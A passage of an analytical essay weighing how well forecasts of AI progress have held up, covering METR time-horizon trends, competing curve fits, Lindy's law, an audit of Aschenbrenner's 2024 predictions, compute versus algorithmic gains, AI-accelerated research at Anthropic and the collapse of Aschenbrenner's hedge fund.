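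The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* was aimed mainly at *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives before 2030. The post objected that METR's chart had few points and didn't support such dates even when taken at face value. It estimated that inventing an important new idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD, which on METR's trend meant human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. It said that people who expected it sooner were assuming AI would speed up AI research, which "is no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument".

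Two of the scenario's authors replied that its forecasts were not based mainly on METR's chart, and one noted that the scenario was almost finished before the chart came out. One of them had been slightly relieved to see the chart, because it implied later dates than his own. In 2026 the critic added a note at the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The critic didn't say in the note what about, but had written in the comments that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years, and that it would be a reason to reconsider if METR's results held up.

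The point about circular reasoning still holds despite the note. One commenter had predicted that the line would steepen as AI began to help with research, and the line did steepen. But this began in 2024, when even the best models had time horizons of well under an hour, so help from AI is unlikely to have started it.

A forecast's apparent failure can also be misleading. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". The November readings, 27 hours or a working week, lie between her median and her 80th percentile. The tasks had changed in between,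 so the comparison is loose, but her original forecast was not as far off as it had seemed in March. She had also started from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January. From that starting point, even the old growth rate gives almost 20 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 8 if one starts from an hour in March 2025. Forecasters who restart from the latest point each year can therefore keep using an old growth rate long after the data have stopped fitting the old trend line.

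### Level and slope

Becker's other main idea is that AI abilities differ greatly in level between fields but improve at similar rates. Models may be much worse at judging research ideas than at competitive programming, but both abilities may double every three to seven months. He offers this as a starting point and says he doesn't literally believe it. METR compared several fields and found similar exponential trends with very different time horizons, which supports his idea.

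If he is right, models will eventually do well at most of the things critics say they do badly. A field in which horizons are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the current pace. If growth rates differ between fields, the gap may never close, so whether they differ is the most important open question about the chart.

The best evidence against him comes from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on that work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Becker allows for such a difference in level, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest. This result is suggestive at most,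 because it covers only four months at one company and Naam had to infer the METR figures from scores on another index.

Becker is sceptical that reinforcement learning caused a general acceleration in 2024. He suspects that the tasks METR can measure increasingly resemble the tasks companies train on, since both need answers that a computer can check easily. Epoch AI likewise found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Becker offers two other possible explanations. METR's harder tasks may happen to suit AI, or the apparent acceleration may be "dumb luck", since about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably tell a real bend from noise. He added that luck would become less plausible as more data came in, and more data has since come in.

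METR's November report included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use, and staff scored the results. Faisal reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above", though METR still judged none of the designs good enough to use. This suggests some improvement, but two verbal grades are not enough to estimate its rate.

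### The Wharton curve

Several critics expected growth to level off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a *sigmoid* to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and then flattens. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. They wrote that the data "does not support exponential growth", though they still found continued exponential growth plausible. Their stated goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile existing forecasts were.

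Their curve has the form h = γ·σ(x), where x increases steadily with a model's release date, σ rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. At the inflection point σ is one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. An inflection in early June therefore implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

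METR had already published a higher figure, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, but the Wharton data ended with a November model at 173 minutes. The Opus 4.5 estimate was uncertain enough to excuse leaving it out. Two weeks after the paper came out, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the low end of its estimated range, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling.

The fitting method made an early ceiling likely. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the time. Predicting 10 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 5 adds only 25 to the sum of squares, but missing the 173-minute model by 10% adds about 300. The last few models therefore determine almost all of the fitted curve, and the long exponential rise before them has very little effect. The sigmoid had a far smaller error than METR's exponential by this measure, though Ge and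 colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

METR's objection to such curves is more basic. Well before the inflection point, the sigmoid σ(x) is almost exactly eˣ, so a curve with twice the ceiling and a later inflection passes through practically the same points. Data from the rising part therefore cannot show where growth levels off, or rule out that it will. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, found four models that fitted the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

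Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning, which companies began training explicitly in 2024. They proved that a product of several staggered sigmoids keeps growing until the last one flattens. On this account, reasoning began to drive growth just as base models levelled off, and growth would end unless another breakthrough followed. The fitted model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and diverged from METR's exponential in July. Kinniment and colleagues' figures for November show no plateau, so this forecast has failed too, at least on its dates. Ge and colleagues thought that people who know the field should judge whether to expect a new breakthrough.

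### As long again

Scott Alexander ranked the Wharton curve first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", followed by the solar forecasts and then by United Nations projections that kept predicting falling birth rates would level off. His *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that this need not happen "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". Alexander was a little unfair to treat the curve as a plain prediction, given the Wharton paper's disclaimers, though the firmer sentences in its abstract made that reading understandable.

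He also agrees with them more than his tone suggests. His example of a real sigmoid is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. The gains from each generation levelled off as the next took over, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h. This pattern matches the Wharton product of sigmoids. The two sides disagree about what to assume when the next generation is unknown.

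Alexander thinks the best way to predict when growth will level off is to understand the process behind it, as with an epidemic. Failing that, he recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is unlikely to erupt within the hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

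Alexander's 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years follows from assuming that an observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. If a trend has lasted t years and will last T in total, the fraction already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years only if t/T is no more than t/(t + s), and the probability of that is t/(t + s). Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so t is 7. The chance that it continues for at least two more years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. Setting s equal to t gives a probability of one half, so "as long again" is the median. Alexander's "on average" is a slip, because the average under this distribution is infinite.

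The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when Aschenbrenner's image-recognition series starts | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when time horizons began to double faster | 2 years | 50% |

There is a strong case for using the last row. Alexander says we should count a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and METR's line changed shape in 2024. But that change was an acceleration, and the rule doesn't predict the direction of the next one, so a 50% chance that tenfold annual growth ends within two years is compatible with growth slowing down or speeding up further.

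The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began to argue about this trend because it had become impressive, and if trends tend to attract attention late in life, Lindy's law overestimates how long they have left. The law also assumes ignorance, but everyone in the dispute knows something relevant. Aschenbrenner expected growth to slow around the end of the decade because of limits on budgets, chips and hiring. Lindy's law gives the trend a 64% chance of outlasting 2030, and anyone who accepts his reasons should give a lower figure. Some readers complained that the calculation presents ignorance as mathematics. Alexander partly concedes this, answering "I don't know" to his own question about what his assumed distribution even means in the case of AI.

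Still, the rule avoids the mistakes in both jokes. It would have given the trillion-pound baby's growth a 2.5% chance of lasting to age ten, and it would not have led solar forecasters to expect a halt every year. Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either model the process or explain why they reject the rule's default. But by his own figures, that default is an even chance that the trend breaks by 2033, so a forecaster who counts on growth beyond that date needs a model just as much.

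## How the forecast and the fund built on it have fared

Aschenbrenner put numbers and dates on his trend lines, so other people could check them. In June 2025, a year after the essay appeared, a LessWrong contributor compared them with public data and concluded that most had held up. The comparison covered the three drivers of progress (training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling). It also covered the industry's largest training cluster, investment, chip production, electricity and revenue.

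### The audit of June 2025

For training compute, the auditor started from GPT-4, at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and drew a line rising by half an OOM a year. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was about 0.4 OOMs above this line. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 below it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about 0.24 below, based on a speculative estimate of 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, was 0.76 below. The auditor called half an OOM a year plausible, which is fair, but these models hardly test that rate, because the growth they imply since GPT-4 ranges from less than 0.2 OOMs a year for Behemoth to 0.7 for Grok 3.

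The auditor's figure for algorithms spreads the gains over the wrong period. The auditor multiplied the published gains from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), models that use only some of their parts for each token, and better-chosen data, and got a total of 3.5 to 10 times. Over the fifteen months the auditor used, that is 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, which fits the essay's figure of 0.5. But twenty-seven months had passed since GPT-4's release, and over that period the same gains amount to only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. One commenter also doubted the gains from optimisers, because many are said to bring large savings but few are widely adopted. However, the laboratories keep their best methods secret, so a total based on published ones is probably too low.

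The audit is weakest where it converts unhobbling into OOMs, a step the auditor admitted was not rigorous. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, which the auditor counted as a 4.5-fold gain. But a ratio of scores doesn't measure a gain in compute. A model that goes from 1% to 4.5% would get the same credit, and one that starts at 50% could never gain more than a factor of two. The auditor used a list of such cases to estimate a gain of 0.56 OOMs a year, with wide uncertainty.

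Among the industrial measures, investment and chip production were on schedule. Four big companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, not all of it for AI, against a forecast of roughly $300 billion worldwide. Electricity was on schedule only if capacity under contract or construction was included. The largest known clusters had the equivalent of 100,000 to 150,000 H100 chips, short of the 300,000 that the trend line implied.

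Revenue also ran behind the forecast. Microsoft had passed the first milestone, $10 billion a year from AI, but no company had reported the $20 to 40 billion due by December 2025. Growth has since sped up sharply. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of eight times in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to a letter from Aschenbrenner to his investors that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). It doubled every three to four months, compared with every six months in the essay. Aschenbrenner had expected a leading company to reach $100 billion by the middle of 2026. At its recent pace, Anthropic would reach that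 figure about five months late.

The auditor checked what went into AI models and what companies earned from them, but not what the models could do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* partly fills that gap. The best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This favors the forecast, but the index doesn't show what score would match an "AI researcher", and the essay's chart marked that level without measuring it.

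### Less compute, better algorithms

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supplied a much better number for compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The essay's compute line rises by 1.67 OOMs, a factor of 46, from GPT-4's 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to 9.7×10²⁶ in July 2026. Kaplan's ceiling is one OOM below the July figure. The gap was about 0.7 OOMs in January and 1.2 by December, and the true gap is wider because many of the models used considerably less than the ceiling.

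Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. The audit's figure for Claude Opus 4 is probably too high as well, because it exceeds the compute Anthropic used for most of its models a year later. If so, the audit overstated how well the compute trend line held, at least for Anthropic.

The figure covers only Anthropic, and "most" leaves out the company's largest models, which matter most here because Aschenbrenner drew his line through the largest training runs. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reported Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. He considered 3×10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, which would still be half an OOM below the line for mid-2026. He guessed 1.5×10²⁷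 for the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, which would be about 0.3 OOMs below the line if the model came out in the middle of that year.

Algorithms, by contrast, seem to have improved faster than the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year that the essay assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

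| Growth from March 2023 to July 2026 | Essay's lines | Ho and colleagues' rate with Kaplan's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.7 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.7 OOMs | 2.6 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 3.3 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs |

The match is closer than such rough figures can support. The compute figure is an upper limit for one company, and the efficiency figure is a field-wide average, which Ho and colleagues published before any of these models existed.

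It is also less of a coincidence than it looks, because researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from performance. If Anthropic reached a certain performance with a third of the compute that outsiders had assumed, its algorithms must have been three times as efficient as they had assumed, and the total does not change. Innovations that depend on scale make the contributions of compute and algorithms even harder to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design that makes training 10% more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

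Kaplan's figures don't change the forecast date of AGI, which depends only on the total of the two trends. They do weaken the case for trusting trendlines. Aschenbrenner asked readers to believe in both lines, and it looks as if one was too steep, the other was too shallow, and the errors cancelled.

The split also affects what happens after 2027. The limit on spending that Aschenbrenner expected to slow progress around the end of the decade matters less if better algorithms account for most of that progress. backslashN drew the gloomier conclusion that international agreements relying on monitoring large clusters would give less protection than their designers hoped.

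### The bend in OpenAI's loss

At OpenAI, the total itself may have risen above the trend line. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of its base models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the published figure is the average over all tokens.

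*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses data on 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Ordinary scaling would flatten the curve over time. The usual scaling law is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute and E is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall in loss is smaller than the last. A sudden steepening therefore needs a jump in compute, better algorithms or both.

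In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the loss has fallen steeply mostly because OpenAI is catching up on a backlog, having failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. The timing fits very well, and gw reasonably calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is true. Data from 2027 should decide the matter.

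Even a lasting change in loss would be only indirect evidence about research ability. Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. METR has tried to explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend when two capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so better next-token prediction does not improve long answers to the same degree.

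### Can AI do an AI researcher's job yet?

Aschenbrenner's deadline, the end of 2027, is thirteen months away. The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

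METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

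Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic raised both inputs by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. His argument is good, but if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also deserves some indirect credit for compute's share.

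Measures of activity have grown far more than progress has. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article for the Chinese company Tencent, lists several from Aschenbrenner's letter: Anthropic's agents work about 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and its engineers each deliver over 45 times as much code as in 2024. In Tadepalli's formula, 45 times the labour would make progress eight times as fast even with no extra compute. METR found that progress was only twice as fast. Either much of that code replaces little of what researchers do, or something other than writing code now slows them down.

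A company that improves its models twice as fast with AI's help still needs its researchers, but Aschenbrenner forecast models that could do all of their work. METR's other evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Yet when METR had models design evaluations that autumn, it judged none of the results good enough to use.

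People who expect Aschenbrenner's timeline to hold are again extrapolating trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. In his letter, Aschenbrenner projects that Claude will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, but he concedes that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data.

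"Strikingly plausible" has held up well. In June 2024 most people did not expect the pace to double with AI getting much of the credit, and even forecasters close to the subject underestimated it. Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The stronger wording, "on course for AGI by 2027", now looks more likely than it did when it was written, but it requires the acceleration to continue through the parts of research that are hardest to score. Better public data would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their research AI performs, which is close to the quantity missing from the essay's right-hand axis.

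### The fund

Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund based on his forecast. The fund, called Situational Awareness like the essay, began with about $225 million from backers including the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how it invested in the AI boom's suppliers, such as data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power companies. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025 and a further 439% in 2026 before the crash. Together, these returns would have multiplied an investment nearly nineteenfold in fifteen months.

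In July 2026 the fund lost 67%. Its leverage had reportedly reached about four to one. When shares in AI infrastructure fell sharply, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell almost all its listed shares, reportedly to the trading firm Citadel. If four to one means four dollars of shares for every dollar of investors' money, a 17% fall in those shares would have been enough to cause the loss, and a 25% fall would have left investors with nothing.

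Reports differ on the dollar amounts. Stanciuc says the fund grew past $20 billion, 凤凰网 puts it at about $40 billion just before July, and Varun puts the July loss at about $35 billion, although a 67% loss on $40 billion would be $27 billion. The percentages are more consistent. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports a 65% loss after fees for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year through September, which is what remains of a 439% gain after a 65% loss. Going by these returns, someone who invested in April 2025 still had about six and a half times the original stake at the end of September 2026, while someone who invested at the end of June 2026 had about a third of it.

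Stanciuc blames the fund's risk management rather than the idea behind it, and much supports this view. Varun quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote in the New Yorker that Aschenbrenner had predicted the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, the troubles of software companies and models that outperform PhDs at intellectual tasks. "All this has occurred", Witt wrote. AI models did not get worse in July, and a fund that had not borrowed would have had a bad month and carried on.

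The loss does count against Aschenbrenner's confidence in his views. An investor who borrows has to be right about how prices move along the way as well as where they end up, and a straight line through yearly data doesn't show when a bad month is coming. Aschenbrenner admitted in the essay that "the error bars are large", but the fund's borrowing left little room for error. He has blamed an "arrogant West Coast attitude" towards the people who thought he was wrong about AI. Musk joked that the fund should rename itself to admit that it lacked situational awareness. A few hours later he added that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence, but that timing matters enormously when investing in a volatile exponential.

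If the loss is irrelevant to the forecast, so is the 439% gain. Share prices reflect what other investors expect companies to earn, so the fund's gains are decent evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw the spending boom before the market did, but hardly evidence about when a machine will be able to do research.

Aschenbrenner's 167-page letter to investors, dated 24 November 2026, is bolder than the essay. In it he forecasts superintelligence in 2028 and says that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way. Dina reports that the fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and that Aschenbrenner is hiring a chief risk officer. The fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in the company whose progress provides much of his evidence.

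The letter still attributes past growth in effective compute about equally to hardware and algorithms, each contributing roughly a factor of three a year. But Aschenbrenner no longer expects the old rate to continue. He thinks AI has already made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, and that 2027 will bring two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. Kaplan published his own figures ten days after the letter.

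He also forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which 凤凰网 describes as a further sevenfold increase in roughly a year. His headline figure is lower than both estimates from a model he calls naive, which is fitted to past revenue. That model gives $6.3 trillion if AI progresses three times as fast, and about $2 trillion after allowing for how slowly businesses adopt new technology.
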